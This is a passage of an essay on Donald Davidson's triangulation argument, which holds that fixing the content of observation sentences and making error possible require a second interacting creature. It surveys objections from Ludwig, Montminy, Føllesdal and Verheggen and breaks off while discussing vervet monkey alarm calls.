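# Davidson's triangulation argument against perceptual externalism

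## What an observation sentence is and what might give it content

Perceptual externalism is the view that the content of a belief formed by looking at something depends on the features of the world that cause beliefs of that sort and make them true. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) held this view for decades, but from the 1980s on he also argued that it could not work for a perceiver on her own. He claimed that a creature can have thoughts about cows, or anything else around it, only if it has a history of reacting to things alongside another creature, with each noticing how the other reacts. Davidson called this arrangement of two creatures and a shared object triangulation.

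Suppose a woman stops at a gate, sees a cow in the field and says "That's a cow." Many things caused her to say it. Nerve cells fired in her brain because light from the cow had struck her retinas. The cow was there because a farmer let it out that morning, because its parents bred some years earlier, because people long ago tamed wild oxen, and so on back to the big bang. If almost any one of these events had not happened, she would have kept quiet or said something else. Yet her sentence is about the cow, not her retinas, the farmer or the taming of oxen, and it is surprisingly hard to say why.

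Someone who sincerely utters a sentence claims that something is so, and what she claims is the sentence's content. The content determines the conditions under which the sentence is true. When the woman at the gate says "That's a cow", her sentence is true if the thing she has in view is a cow and false if it is a pony. Beliefs have content in the same sense. "That's a cow" is also an observation sentence, a term Davidson took over from his mentor W. V. Quine. Speakers accept or reject an observation sentence on the spot, according to what they perceive. "It's raining" is another example, but "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" is not, because speakers can't tell whether it is true by looking around.

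Observation sentences matter because other sentences seem to depend on them for their content. In his essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) imagines someone who has read about guanacos, which are relatives of the llama, but has never seen one. She may well recognize a guanaco when she sees it. Her belief "That's a guanaco" gets its content from other words she knows, such as "llama", "camel" and "animal". Someone else might know that guanacos are not llamas and still say "guanaco" whenever a llama walks past. Neither belief gets its content from its own usual cause. But this dependence on other words cannot go on for ever, and Davidson thought it ended in "the direct exposures that anchor thought and language to the world".

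The cow is the distal stimulus of the woman's utterance, the object or event out in the world that prompts it. The proximal stimulus is the cow's effect at her sense organs, here the pattern of light on her retinas and the nerve activity that follows. Davidson thought the fact that people talk about distal things needed explaining, even though it may seem obvious. His example was a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell because the bell has so often come with food. The dog would salivate just as readily if someone made the air near its ears vibrate in the same way without a bell, or set off the right nerve endings directly. The nearer cause is also more reliable, because the same stimulation always produces the response, whereas a bell (or a cow) produces it only when nothing gets in the way. If the stimulus is simply whatever most reliably produces the response, the stimulation of the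 nerve endings is a better candidate than the bell.

### Perceptual and social externalism

In *Externalisms*, Davidson distinguishes two main kinds of externalism. Social externalism is the view that what a person thinks depends in some way on her "interaction with other thinkers". Perceptual externalism is the view that "a necessary connection" ties the contents of certain thoughts to "the features of the world that make them true". The word "certain" allows for thoughts about things a person has only read about, such as guanacos. The word "necessary" makes the view a strong one. On this view, a history of cows causing the thought that a cow is present is part of what makes it that thought, and not just something that helps people acquire it.

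One motive for the view comes from how people learn to talk. Children learn a language by watching others speak about things in plain sight, so what speakers mean generally reflects what prompts their words, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains. The main alternative is to locate content in the head, in mental images or ideas. Davidson objected that these could stay the same even if the world were very different, which leaves it unclear how thinking with them could be thinking about the world. Verheggen (2017), defending Davidson's position in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, adds that inner items are no less ambiguous than outer causes. A mental picture of a cow is equally a picture of an animal and of a brown surface, and something would still have to settle which the thinker takes it to show.

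Davidson accepts perceptual externalism, though he spends much of *Externalisms* finding fault with other people's versions of it. He says he has "long subscribed" to the view, and he credits the philosopher Tyler Burge with a good recent statement of it. He objects to versions that leave out a second creature, including Burge's. According to Burge, a perceptual belief gets its content from its "normal" cause. Davidson complains that Burge does not say which cause is the normal one and has no serious account of error.

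Davidson was also dissatisfied with existing versions of social externalism. He was most interested in the one Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, on which a person grasps a sentence if she uses it in situations relevantly like those in which others would use it. Davidson thought that this explains, at best, when two people mean the same thing, but not what they mean. His own position combines social and perceptual externalism. As Verheggen puts it, the perceptual side can be secured only through the social side. His social requirement is fairly undemanding, since speakers need not use words as their neighbours do. He argued that if the last two people on earth spoke Sherpa and English, each could still come to understand the other, and that would be enough to meet the requirement.

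### Which cause, and what would be a mistake?

Davidson's two complaints about Burge can be put as questions to any account of observation sentences. Which of the many causes of an utterance of "That's a cow" is the sentence about? And what would make the utterance a mistake?

Davidson wrote in 1999 that the causes of a lone creature's responses are "doubly indeterminate", in distance and in width. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, calls these the distance problem and the aspect problem.

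The distance problem is about which link in the causal chain gives an observation sentence its content. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, lists four candidates: the causes that all cows have in common, the cow itself, events between the cow and the observer, and events at the observer's sensory surfaces. All four recur from one occasion to the next, so recurrence cannot single out one of them.

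The aspect problem remains even if everyone agrees that the sentence is about something in the field. It might be about a cow, an animal, a brown surface, or a stretch of pasture with a cow in the middle of it. In *Donald Davidson*, Verheggen (2019) gives the example of a speaker who calls out as a rabbit passes. The speaker could be responding to the rabbit, its fur, or its speed. The rabbit and its fur are in the same place, so we can't distinguish them by measuring distance more accurately.

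Considering only utterances made in good conditions, such as clear daylight and a sober speaker with sharp eyes, excludes some odd cases but doesn't determine which cause of an ordinary utterance is the relevant one. Even on the clearest day, the cow, its brown surface and the pattern on the retina are all among the causes. Saying that "cow" is a word for a kind of animal doesn't settle the matter, because the same question arises for "animal". Words whose relevant causes are already settled can help settle others, but we would still need to explain how the first ones get settled.

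Davidson took both the distance problem and the aspect problem seriously, but not all philosophers who like his argument give them equal weight. Verheggen thinks there is no distance problem, because we can rightly describe even a solitary creature as reacting to things around it. In her view, the argument depends on the aspect problem.

Suppose the farmer has stood a convincing plywood cow in the field, and the woman at the gate says "That's a cow" of it. She says "cow" in front of both cows and good plywood fakes. Perhaps she has the concept of a cow and has misapplied it, as most people would say. Or perhaps her word covers cows and their lookalikes, and she has applied it correctly. Davidson saw nothing wrong with a concept that covers both, and "that's why it's hard to say what makes it possible to go wrong". A simple machine could be disposed to react to cows alone, or to cows and fakes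 alike, without believing anything, let alone anything false.

If a sentence is about whatever in the world causes people to utter it, mistakes become even harder to explain. The plywood would be part of what "That's a cow" is about, so the woman would be right. James reports in *Triangulating Triangulation* that Davidson came to see that interpreting sentences by their distal causes would make them true every time anyone uttered them. Appealing to nerve endings instead does not obviously help, because a cow and a good fake may produce much the same pattern on the retina, and a sentence about that pattern would be true in both cases.

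### Fixing content, discovering it and justifying a belief

Both questions are about what fixes content, that is, what makes the woman's sentence about a cow. How anyone else could discover this is a separate matter, and discovering it can be difficult for ordinary reasons. In one of Davidson's examples, an interpreter has noticed that a speaker says "ratón" whenever a mouse appears, and then hears him say it of a mechanical mouse. The interpreter doesn't yet know whether the word covers mechanical mice or the speaker has made a mistake. There is a fact about which it is, and a sensible way to find out is to show the speaker the mechanism and see what he says next.

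Davidson makes a much stronger claim about a creature that has never interacted with another. He says that without a second creature "there can be no answer to the question" of what the first is responding to, and he insists that the problem is not one of verification. If he is right, a perfect record of the solitary creature's movements and brain states would not reveal what it was thinking about, because there would be no such fact to reveal.

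However, Davidson did not completely separate what fixes content from how we discover it. From the 1970s on, he studied meaning by asking how an interpreter could work out a stranger's language from scratch, and he expected the answer to show what meaning consists in. That step depends on an assumption he made throughout his career, that meaning is public, so a well-placed observer could in principle learn everything that belongs to it. Ludwig traces Davidson's externalism to this demand that the facts about thought be recoverable from outside. Someone who rejects the demand can say that a solitary creature does think about cows, even though no possible evidence would prove it.

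Verheggen argues that Davidson need not simply assume that meaning is public. Two creatures can triangulate only on things that both can perceive, so if triangulation fixes content, whatever fixes it is publicly observable. Ludwig objects that a more basic assumption remains undefended, namely that something must determine what a thought is about. Verheggen concedes that she can find no argument for this assumption in Davidson, but replies that a philosopher who wants an account of meaning should not give up early and call it a brute fact. That seems a reasonable research policy, but it doesn't show that meaning isn't a brute fact.

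Whether a belief is justified is a further question. The woman might be looking through fog, or might have taken the word of a notorious liar. Her belief that a cow is in the field would then be poorly supported, but it would still be a belief about a cow. Davidson begins *Externalisms* by asking how thoughts can be objective, meaning true or false independently of the thinker, and says that this question "is not, in itself, epistemological". He points out that even a sceptic about the external world assumes that beliefs are true or false, since otherwise there would be nothing to doubt. Davidson did draw conclusions about knowledge from his account of content, most famously that our perceptual beliefs cannot be mostly false, but his argument about content does not start from them.

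### Where the idea appears in Davidson's work

Davidson never set out the whole argument in one place. The idea that causes fix content came first, and he developed it in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", written in 1981 and published in 1983. Triangulation enters in the closing lines of "Rational Animals", a 1981 talk published in 1982. There it is only an analogy, and Davidson does not use it to explain which cause a thought is about. A man bolted to the ground, he says, could not tell how far away things are, because judging distance takes two points of view. Similarly, a creature can have the idea of how things are objectively only if it communicates with another through language.

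Davidson returned to triangulation in "The Conditions of Thought", a 1988 talk published in 1989. In "Epistemology Externalized" (1991), he uses the example of a cow to argue that thoughts such as "There's a cow" get their content from what has typically caused similar thoughts, and he now asks what that typical cause is. The example of the dog and the bell comes from "The Second Person", which he gave as a talk in Paris in 1989 and published in 1992, reusing some pages from "The Conditions of Thought". He presses both questions on Burge together in "Externalisms", which he read at Karlovy Vary in September 1996 and published in 2001.

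Davidson's remarks on triangulation are so scattered that readers disagree about what they amount to. James objects to the phrase "the triangulation argument", which Davidson never used, and regards triangulation as a model that Davidson used for several purposes, chiefly to explain how anyone acquires the concept of objective truth. Verheggen finds a single argument, but admits that she has made explicit a connection Davidson left unstated, between fixing meanings and having that concept. Davidson briefly describes how he came to the idea in a footnote to *Externalisms*. He recalls suggesting early on that the content of an observation sentence is its "common cause", by which he meant the cause common to one speaker's various utterances. Quine asked him in conversation how anyone could tell which causes belonged together, and at that time, Davidson writes, "I had not yet appreciated the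 importance of the social element."

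## How a second observer is meant to pick out the cause

In "The Second Person", Davidson moves from the dog that salivates at a bell to a child learning the word "table". When the babbling child happens to make a sound like "table" with a table in plain view, an adult rewards it. After enough repetitions, the child says "table" whenever it sees one. The difficulty about the dog applies here too. The pattern of light on the child's eyes causes the sound more reliably than the table does, so we need a reason to call the table the stimulus.

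Davidson answers that picking out the table or the bell as the cause seems natural because it is natural for us. We group tables together without effort, but not the patterns of light they cast on a child's retinas, which change with every step the child takes. Similarly, we hear one ringing of the bell as like another and see one bout of the dog's salivating as like another, so we connect the ringing with the salivating.

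Davidson finds three patterns of similarity in the scene with the child. The child finds tables similar, the adult finds tables similar, and the adult finds the child's utterances of "table" similar. One line runs from the child to the table, another from the adult to the table, and a third between the child and the adult. The first two lines meet at what Davidson calls "the" stimulus, which is the common cause of the child's and the adult's responses.

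We can ask what makes the child say "table" only once the adult has grouped the child's utterances, because we first need to know which events count as its saying "table". Ludwig observes that the things a creature does on different occasions are alike and unlike in endless ways. A child who shouts the word while pointing and later mumbles it while eating has done the same thing twice only by some standard of sameness.

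### Whose sense of similarity?

A person watching the lesson through a one-way mirror could do everything the adult does except hand out rewards. She too would find the tables alike and the child's utterances alike, and would conclude that the child was responding to tables. But she would be picking the cause that stands out to her from among many. The blog post *Triangulation* (2021) gives the example of a canine neurologist who wants to know what sets off a particular bark and might naturally name an event in the dog's nervous system. The dog's owner, who has different interests, might name a different cause, and nothing about the dog shows that either is wrong.

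Davidson himself objects that relying on an onlooker is circular. He wanted to explain what it is for a creature to classify things. If we say that the creature responds to things we classify together, we have used the ability we were trying to explain. In *Externalisms*, he says that both Burge and Kripke do this without noticing. Burge assumes we already know which stimuli are relevantly similar, and Kripke assumes we already know which responses are. Davidson contrasts "an external commentator slipping in his categories" with a participant who observes another participant.

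Davidson explains the difference by imagining that he is watching a lioness stalk a gazelle. Whenever the gazelle changes course to escape, she changes course to intercept it, so he says that she is after the gazelle. He could support this by seeing how other lionesses behave around other gazelles, but he would still be choosing the object of her attention according to what catches his own. When a second lioness joins the hunt, he can group what the first does with what the second does at the same times and places, and look for the shared cause. He then no longer has to rely entirely on what stands out to him. The two animals need not do similar things. One might run while the other cowers, as long as each is doing what it has done before on such occasions.

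Even with two lionesses, Davidson still decides which of their movements count as the same response. He therefore has the lionesses cooperate to corner the gazelle, each watching how the other reacts when the gazelle turns. Each lioness now treats the other's movements as alike by responding to them alike. Davidson describes this as seeing the similarity of one animal's responses "through the eyes of another animal". Which similarities count now depends on what matters to lionesses rather than on what interests a philosopher watching them.

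Animals can respond to one another without forming a triangle in Davidson's sense. In his example of fish swimming in formation, a fish can keep its place in the shoal without connecting its neighbour's turns with anything else in the water. Some primates, however, have different calls for eagles, snakes and lions, and those that hear a call take the right kind of cover even if they have not seen the predator. They have what Davidson calls a "double take on the world", since they can respond to an eagle directly or through another animal's response to it. He also describes an African bird that craves honey but cannot break into a hive, so it leads human hunters to one, correcting their course along the way, and gets a share. Davidson denies that the bird believes or intends anything. He claims only that a triangle of this kind is necessary for thought, which in his view also requires language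 and an awareness that one can be wrong.

Putting the second creature inside the scene may not solve the problem. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (Montminy 2003) describes Robinson, who has spent his entire life alone on an island and says "banana" when he sees a banana. Friday then arrives, and he finds bananas similar to one another and Robinson's utterances similar to one another. But we wanted to know why Robinson's word was about bananas and not about patterns of stimulation at his own sense organs. We now also need to know what makes it true that Friday is grouping bananas together, and not the stimulations he gets from them. Montminy concludes that Davidson cannot rest his case on what Friday finds natural. Friday must matter because the banana causes his response as well as Robinson's.

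### Intersecting the causal chains

We can test this idea on the cow. Call the woman at the gate A. On the far side of the field is a French walker, B, who says "Vache" when he sees a cow. (Davidson uses the same pair of words.) A and B can see each other, and each has learned what usually prompts the other's word. Leaving out most of the steps, the causes of their utterances are:

- **A:** big bang → people tame wild oxen → farmer lets the cow out → cow stands in the field → light travels to A → A's retinas → A's brain → "Cow"
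- **B:** big bang → people tame wild oxen → farmer lets the cow out → cow stands in the field → light travels to B → B's retinas → B's brain → "Vache"

The next step is to keep only the items on both lists. Neither observer's retinas helped make the other speak, so both pairs are excluded. Their brains are excluded for the same reason, and so is the light, since different light entered each observer's eyes. Davidson makes the same point about two observers of a cow, who share neither "the neural turbulence that stirs in their brains" nor the photons streaming in. That leaves the big bang, the taming of oxen, the farmer and the cow.

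Adding B rules out A's retinas, which were the strongest alternative to the cow when A was alone. However, as Ludwig objects, the method cannot rule out anything that happened before the cow came into view, because whatever brought the cow there helped cause both utterances. If the common causes of all cows were a problem with one observer, they are just as much of a problem with two. Repeating the experiment with another farmer's cow rules out the first cow's owner, but not the domestication of wild oxen.

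Davidson therefore needs a further rule, and he states one in a late essay, "Interpretation: Hard in Theory, Easy in Practice". He says the relevant cause is "the nearest mutual cause of the joint reaction". Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, quotes the phrase and doubts that the rule works in general. It does work for the cow, at least as long as we treat the cow as a single item. If we trace the causes of either utterance backwards, the cow is the first one we reach that is also a cause of the other utterance.

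There is a reasonable case for preferring nearer causes to more remote ones. Once the cow is in plain view, A and B would say the same words however it got there. But if A were alone, the same reasoning would lead past the cow to her nerve endings, since she would say the same words whatever had stimulated them in the same way. So Davidson needs nearness to exclude the farmer and the big bang, and he needs the requirement that the cause be shared to exclude the retinas.

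The nearest cause that A and B share also depends on where they stand. From opposite sides of the field they see opposite flanks of the cow, so their nearest shared cause is the cow itself. If B joins A at the gate, they both see the same flank, which is arguably nearer than the cow as a whole. Yet nobody thinks that the meaning of A's word changes when B moves.

### Two people watching television

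Ludwig tests the rule on two people watching television on a couch. In his earlier version of the example, they are watching the news and both exclaim at the same moment. Suppose they shout "An explosion!" The causal chain runs from the explosion, perhaps thousands of miles away, through the television station, the signal in the cable box at the edge of the yard, the screen and the light in front of it to each viewer's eyes. Everything in the chain before the eyes is a cause of both shouts. Ludwig says the nearest of these common causes is the light in front of the screen, but the viewers are not talking about light.

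Whether the viewers share the light depends on how finely we divide up events. No photon enters both viewers' eyes, so if we count each photon separately, their nearest shared cause is the screen. If we count all the light leaving the screen as a single event, they do share it, but then A and B also share the light leaving the cow, and "Cow" is about light. A similar problem arises when a dog and its trainer both hear a bell, because the moving air just outside the bell affects them both. We cannot decide how finely to divide up events by comparing causal chains, and neither way of dividing up the light makes the shout about the explosion.

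The best reply is that Davidson's rule is for the observation sentences people learn first. The viewers already knew what "explosion" meant, just as a person can know what "guanaco" means without having met one. This seems to me a good answer for the explosion, but it doesn't help with the screen. "That's bright" is about as simple as an observation sentence can be, and a child might well learn it from a parent on the couch. The child and the parent would be talking about the screen, but the rule could still pick out the light in front of it.

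Another possible repair is to look for a cause that the viewers repeatedly share, since the screen stays the same while the news changes every night. Ludwig replies that similar broadcasts come with similar causal chains, so the signal in the cable and the activity in the studio recur as regularly as the glowing screen.

Ludwig also makes a more general argument in terms of relativity theory. Since no influence can travel faster than light, only things in an event's past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached it, might have contributed to the event. When we pick out one causal chain within the cone, we treat everything else in it as background. For example, sunrise made A and B speak if we take the cow's presence for granted, but the cow's arrival did if we take daylight for granted. The two chains drawn above therefore already involve a choice about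 what to treat as background, and Ludwig concludes that two responses never have just one common cause.

A further difficulty is how to sort causes into types. A and B's responses might correlate with cows, but also with a type that seems arbitrary to us, such as "cow, or pony at dusk, or cow-shaped hedge". Ludwig argues that if we allow any type connected to the response by some rough law, a second observer will hardly help us narrow the types down to one. If we allow only the types that stand out for us, we are relying on facts about our own psychology. He thinks Davidson cannot do this, because Davidson wanted public facts about behaviour and surroundings to settle what people think, without assuming any thoughts at the start. Restricting the types in this way also assumes that other creatures notice what we notice, which is safe to assume about other people but less safe about an animal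 that lives by smell or can detect magnetic fields.

Davidson answers the worry about other creatures in "The Second Person", where he says that teaching works only if teacher and child naturally group things in much the same way. He concludes that to be a speaker "there must be others enough like oneself". He treats a shared sense of similarity as a condition of having a language, so he would not see a problem in having assumed it. Verheggen goes further and rejects the terms of Ludwig's challenge. She says we cannot give the account from a detached, third-person point of view and have to begin with people who are already talking to each other. This fairly describes what Davidson intended, since he did not think anyone could explain thought in terms that leave thought out. But it makes the intersecting lines much less important. Two people who already divide the world into cows and tables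 can easily find the cause they share, and the lines do not explain how they came to divide it that way.

### Føllesdal's objection and Davidson's reply

Dagfinn Føllesdal put a similar objection to Davidson in a 1999 volume of essays on his work, which also contains Davidson's reply. James (2016) examines the exchange in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*. Føllesdal understood triangulation as a causal theory of perception. On this theory, causal chains stretch back without end from the sense organs of a teacher and a learner, and the learner's word refers to the last cause the two chains share. Føllesdal felt "unease" when people who hold such theories "speak as if causality can individuate objects". The causes of A's utterance, for example, include events throughout a large, warm, cow-shaped region of the field and some in the grass beside it. His worry may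 have been that a list of these causes gives us no reason to count the region as one thing and leave out the grass.

In conversation, Føllesdal had also given Davidson an example in which two people do not share the relevant cause. An interpreter suspects that a speaker's word "Gavagai" (Quine's invention) means that a rabbit is present. The interpreter can see a rabbit, but a tree hides it from the speaker. The interpreter asks "Gavagai?" and the speaker says no. If the interpreter matches sentences with nearby objects, this answer counts against translating the word as "rabbit", even though the speaker said no only because the tree hid the rabbit.

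In his reply in the volume, Davidson concedes that a causal theory of perception will not work, because to perceive that there is a rabbit one must already have thoughts that can be true or false. As for the tree, he says that animals in a group usually react to a threat or a treat at the same time, and that the exceptions give them an "entering wedge for correction". So the hidden rabbit interested him mainly as a case in which two responses differ, and only secondarily as a puzzle about where the cause is.

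James argues that Føllesdal misunderstood what triangulation was for. In James's view, triangulation without language only makes available objects that creatures can think about once they begin to communicate, and does not settle what their responses are about. James admits that Davidson sometimes writes as though triangulation without language were enough. Davidson suggests both views within a page of *Externalisms*, where he says that a second perceiver makes it "possible to locate the relevant cause", but also that the triangle makes only "(partial) sense" of there being a single focus and is "a step toward" solving the problem he found in Burge.

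On James's reading, the triangle is only a necessary condition, so Davidson can accept that intersecting two causal chains leaves several candidates for the cause. He thereby avoids many of the objections about uniqueness. But Davidson also says that a solitary creature cannot think about cows at all. To defend that claim, he has to show that the triangle helps fix the cause in a way that nothing available to a solitary creature could.

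### Does the second observer add anything?

A solitary creature can perceive an object from more than one position and through more than one sense. Montminy's Robinson can see, smell and feel the banana. The causal routes through his eyes, nose and fingers all lead to his utterance, and the banana is the only earlier point where they meet. Ludwig similarly suggests that a solitary creature can, in effect, triangulate with itself on a table by looking at it, turning away and looking again, by walking round it, or by seeing and touching it at the same time.

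Montminy does not think that this shows Robinson is responding to the banana. We can list every sight, smell and touch that would prompt Robinson to say "banana", and say that he is responding to something on the list. Stimulations on the list produce the word more reliably than bananas do. This is a good reply to the suggestion about Robinson's senses, but it also threatens Davidson's argument. If we may combine Robinson's stimulations in a list joined by "or", it is hard to see why we can't add Friday's to it. Each man would then be responding to something on the longer list, and the cause would again be located at the sense organs.

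Montminy also asks why a thinker must actually meet a second observer. Suppose Robinson looks at a banana and says "banana" shortly before he first meets Friday, and does exactly the same some time afterwards. On Davidson's view, only the later utterance is about a banana. Yet Davidson does not claim that meeting Friday trains Robinson to direct his attention further out into the world. The only difference is in Robinson's history, and Montminy cannot see why this part of it should matter. If an interpreter would have found that the banana caused both Robinson's response and the interpreter's own, that ought to be enough. At most, then, a thinker needs to be able to triangulate, and need not have done it.

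Davidson could reply that history matters to content in general. He argued elsewhere that if lightning struck a dead tree and by chance produced an exact replica of him, the replica would have no thoughts, because it would lack the right history of dealings with the world. Someone who accepts this will not be persuaded by the fact that Robinson behaves the same way on both occasions. But Robinson, unlike the replica, has a long history with bananas. He lacks a history with people, and the replica example gives us no reason to think he needs one.

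Montminy's most radical objection is that Friday's arrival does not solve the original problem. He proposes a strange interpretation on which Robinson's word "banana" refers to "stimulations originating from a banana". A stimulation from a plastic banana does not count, even if it feels exactly the same. Montminy defines these stimulations so that there is one whenever there is a banana, and he adjusts the meanings of the other words to match. "This banana is ripe" then means that a certain stimulation comes from a ripe thing. Every sentence is true in the same circumstances on both interpretations, so nothing Robinson and Friday say or do can show which is right. Insisting that they are talking about the common cause of their responses would not help, because "common cause" can be reinterpreted too.

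Davidson can be defended in two ways. First, Montminy's definition of a stimulation seems to confuse being able to produce something with the thing's already being there. A banana sealed in a block of concrete isn't stimulating anybody, but Montminy says that there is a stimulation because the banana is disposed to produce effects that could in principle reach us. Second, Davidson's rule does not require Robinson to have a phrase for the common cause. According to the rule, his word is about whatever in fact causes both his responses and Friday's. The banana causes both, but the stimulation of Robinson's retinas does not.

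Montminy would probably answer that we are repeating the rule without giving a reason to accept it. He is content to leave the ambiguity unresolved, and he thinks Davidson should be too. Davidson agreed with Quine that the evidence never settles whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, but he did not conclude that nobody means anything. By the same reasoning, Robinson could have thoughts even if nothing settles whether "banana" is about the fruit or the stimulation. Ludwig similarly objects that if Davidson tolerates several equally good answers for two creatures, he needs a reason not to tolerate them for one.

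Ludwig later supported this complaint with his own example of castaways. Robin is an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary person, formed by chance out of sand, sea water and coconuts. She wakes up on a beach and does what that person would have done there, including making noises that sound like English. Suppose that her behaviour fits both an ordinary interpretation and a wildly different one, and that for this reason nothing determines what she thinks. Another duplicate, Friday, has woken up on the far side of the island, and his behaviour also fits both an ordinary interpretation and a wild one. The two meet and become inseparable. The ordinary interpretations of their behaviour fit together, and Ludwig sees no reason why the wild ones shouldn't fit together too. If he is right, anything that was undetermined for Robin alone is still undetermined for the pair.

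Verheggen replies that Ludwig is watching the castaways from outside, but that nobody can interpret Robin or the pair without interacting with them. She adds that the pair differ from Robin because they can settle disagreements with each other. Ludwig's argument also has a gap. Once the castaways meet, they begin to answer each other, and interpretations that fitted each of them separately might not fit their conversation. Ludwig doesn't prove that the wild interpretations would survive, and he recognizes that it would be hard to prove that they could not. But Davidson claims that the second person makes the difference, so it seems fair to expect the proof from his side.

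### Cow, animal or brown surface

Even if Davidson can answer all of this, and A and B are both responding to the thing in the field, the aspect problem remains. The cow, the animal and the brown surface are all on both causal chains, so finding where the chains intersect cannot exclude any of them. The same problem arises for the lionesses, because the lines from the two of them meet at the same point whether they are hunting a gazelle, a running thing or a quantity of meat.

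According to Davidson, the relevant aspect is the one that typically causes relevantly similar responses, and responses are relevantly similar because other people find them similar. In a passage that *Triangulation* quotes from her book, Verheggen objects that we cannot tell from a shared response in what respect the responses are similar. If the field only ever contains brown cows, A may be responding to cows and B to brown animals for years without either noticing.

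The obvious way to pick out the cause is to put something else in the field. Ludwig describes this as an application of Mill's Methods, John Stuart Mill's rules for finding causes by comparing cases in which an effect occurs with cases in which it does not. If A says "Cow" and B says "Vache" when a black-and-white cow appears, neither was responding just to brown surfaces. If both keep quiet when a brown pony appears, their words are not for animals in general.

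This method rules out some candidate causes, but no series of animals will separate cows from undetached cow parts, since the two are always present together. The method also doesn't depend on having two observers. A farmer could lead the same cows and ponies past a solitary creature, note when it responded, and rule out the same candidates.

Verheggen accepts that extra observers do not help by themselves. If creatures respond only passively, she says, we can describe what they are responding to in any number of ways, however many of them seem to give the same response. On her view, then, two lionesses are no closer than one to having a thought about a gazelle. She concludes that speakers have to settle for themselves which similarities count, and that they can do this only by talking to one another.

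## How a second observer is meant to make error possible

When speakers settle between them what counts as a cow, they will sometimes have to admit that something they called a cow isn't one. So asking which cause "That's a cow" is about soon leads to asking what would make saying so a mistake. Davidson thought neither question has an answer for a creature on its own.

Suppose the farmer fits his gate with a camera and a motor, so that it opens for cows and stays shut for ponies, dogs and walkers. The gate sorts cows from other things, perhaps more reliably than the woman who stops there, but it has no concept of a cow. It opens for anything with a certain outline and markings, so it will also open if somebody wheels the plywood cow up to it. The farmer will call this a fault because he wanted a gate for cows, but nothing in the gate itself makes it a fault.

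Davidson finds it hard to explain how anyone can mistake a fake cow for a cow. To make this mistake, a person must have a concept that excludes plywood cows and still apply it to one.

Davidson requires a difference between applying a concept correctly and applying it incorrectly. He also requires the creature itself to grasp that difference, which means having the concept of objectivity, the understanding that its beliefs may be false because the world does not depend on them.

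Davidson further requires that anyone who has concepts be aware that they could misclassify things. But a two-year-old who points at the plywood and says "cow" seems to believe something false, whether or not she knows that beliefs can be false. Verheggen admits that Davidson often simply asserted the requirement and that many commentators were unpersuaded. In her own version of his argument, she tries to derive it.

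### Agreement with other people

In 1982 Saul Kripke published an interpretation of Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Philosophers often credit the resulting view to "Kripke's Wittgenstein" because many doubt that Wittgenstein held it. Davidson says he does not know whether Wittgenstein did.

The view starts from a problem about a single speaker. The woman at the gate has said "cow" a finite number of times. If she has never met a fake, those uses fit the rules "say 'cow' of cows" and "say 'cow' of cows and good plywood copies" equally well. Her dispositions do not help, because they determine only what she will say of the plywood, not what she ought to say. Kripke concludes that no fact about her alone makes one of these rules hers.

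On Kripke's account, we say that a speaker means cow by "cow" when she is inclined to use the word as her community does, and we count a use as wrong when it conflicts with theirs. He is describing when we are entitled to say that someone means something. Verheggen points out that he is not claiming to have found in the community the fact about meaning that he could not find in the individual. Facts about a community would be open to the same doubts.

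Adding other observers seems to explain how the woman can be wrong about the fake cow. Everyone else in the field stops saying "Cow" when they reach the plywood, but she continues, and she is wrong because her response differs from theirs.

Davidson thinks the basic idea is right but that agreement alone is not enough to make error possible. All the sunflowers in a field turn together to face the sun, but nobody supposes that they are following a rule. They have no concepts, so they cannot misapply any. If one of them faced the other way, we would look for a physical cause, such as a shadow or a damaged stem. Adding more creatures with the same disposition makes it more widespread but does not turn it into thought.

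He also takes up a question the philosopher Warren Goldfarb put to Kripke in 1985. If we can't tell when one speaker is going on in the same way, how can we tell when two speakers' responses are alike? A says "Cow" in front of a black cow and B says "Vache". Whether B has done what A did depends on what each of them has been doing all along, and Kripke's problem was that nothing about either of them settles what that is.

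Even if we could identify the crowd's practice, it is unclear why anyone ought to follow it. Other people can punish a speaker who departs from it, but Davidson says that fear of punishment cannot by itself give her the idea that anything is wrong with what she did beyond the fact that others dislike it.

Agreeing with others is also different from being right. If the whole village takes the plywood for a cow, everyone is mistaken even though no one disagrees. Kripke could appeal to what the villagers would say after a closer look, but he would then have to explain why their later answer is better. Agreement does not explain it, since they agreed both times. Davidson thinks that people who have grasped this difference show it by being willing to change their minds because the change fits better with further observations, and not just because their neighbours say something else.

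Davidson keeps one part of Kripke's answer. When one individual goes on saying "Cow" and the crowd stops, their reactions differ in a way that a lone creature's cannot. This difference leaves room for error but does not yet amount to error, because we can still say that the individual has one disposition and the crowd another.

### Noticing that the other has broken a pattern

Davidson adds that each creature must be aware of the other's reactions and connect them with things both can perceive. Suppose again that A is at the gate and B is across the field, and that each associates the other's word with cows. A cow lies down behind a hedge, where B can see it and A can't. B says "Vache" and A says nothing.

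B is now reacting as he always has to cows, but A is not reacting as she always has when a cow is nearby. This is what Davidson means by their responses differing. He attributes such mismatches to ordinary causes, such as a bad viewpoint, weaker eyesight or a duller sense of smell. The plywood produces the opposite mismatch, in which A reacts as she does to cows although no cow is there. B is standing behind the plywood, where he can see the struts, so when he hears A say "Cow" and looks for one, he sees only a board.

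An onlooker could always have distinguished the many occasions when A and B react together from the few when they don't. Davidson argues that A and B can now distinguish them too. He says that the second creature "stands for society" in Kripke's account, and that one such creature is enough.

Davidson concedes that the mismatch doesn't reveal which of them has gone wrong, and says that he wanted only to make sense of there being a norm at all. That is a fair reply, but B's noticing might itself be only a reaction. A dog that hears its bell and gets no food may look puzzled, but we don't conclude that it thinks the bell was false. So far, B has only had an expectation broken. For A to have made a mistake, her "Cow" must have meant that something was so when it wasn't.

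### Monkeys, honeyguides and error

Biologists have studied the kind of primate alarm calls that Davidson gives as an example of triangulation without thought. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, played recorded calls to vervet monkeys when no predators were nearby. The monkeys ran into trees at the leopard alarm, looked up at the eagle alarm and looked down at the snake alarm. Adults gave the eagle alarm mainly in response to martial eagles, but infants gave it in response to many other birds.

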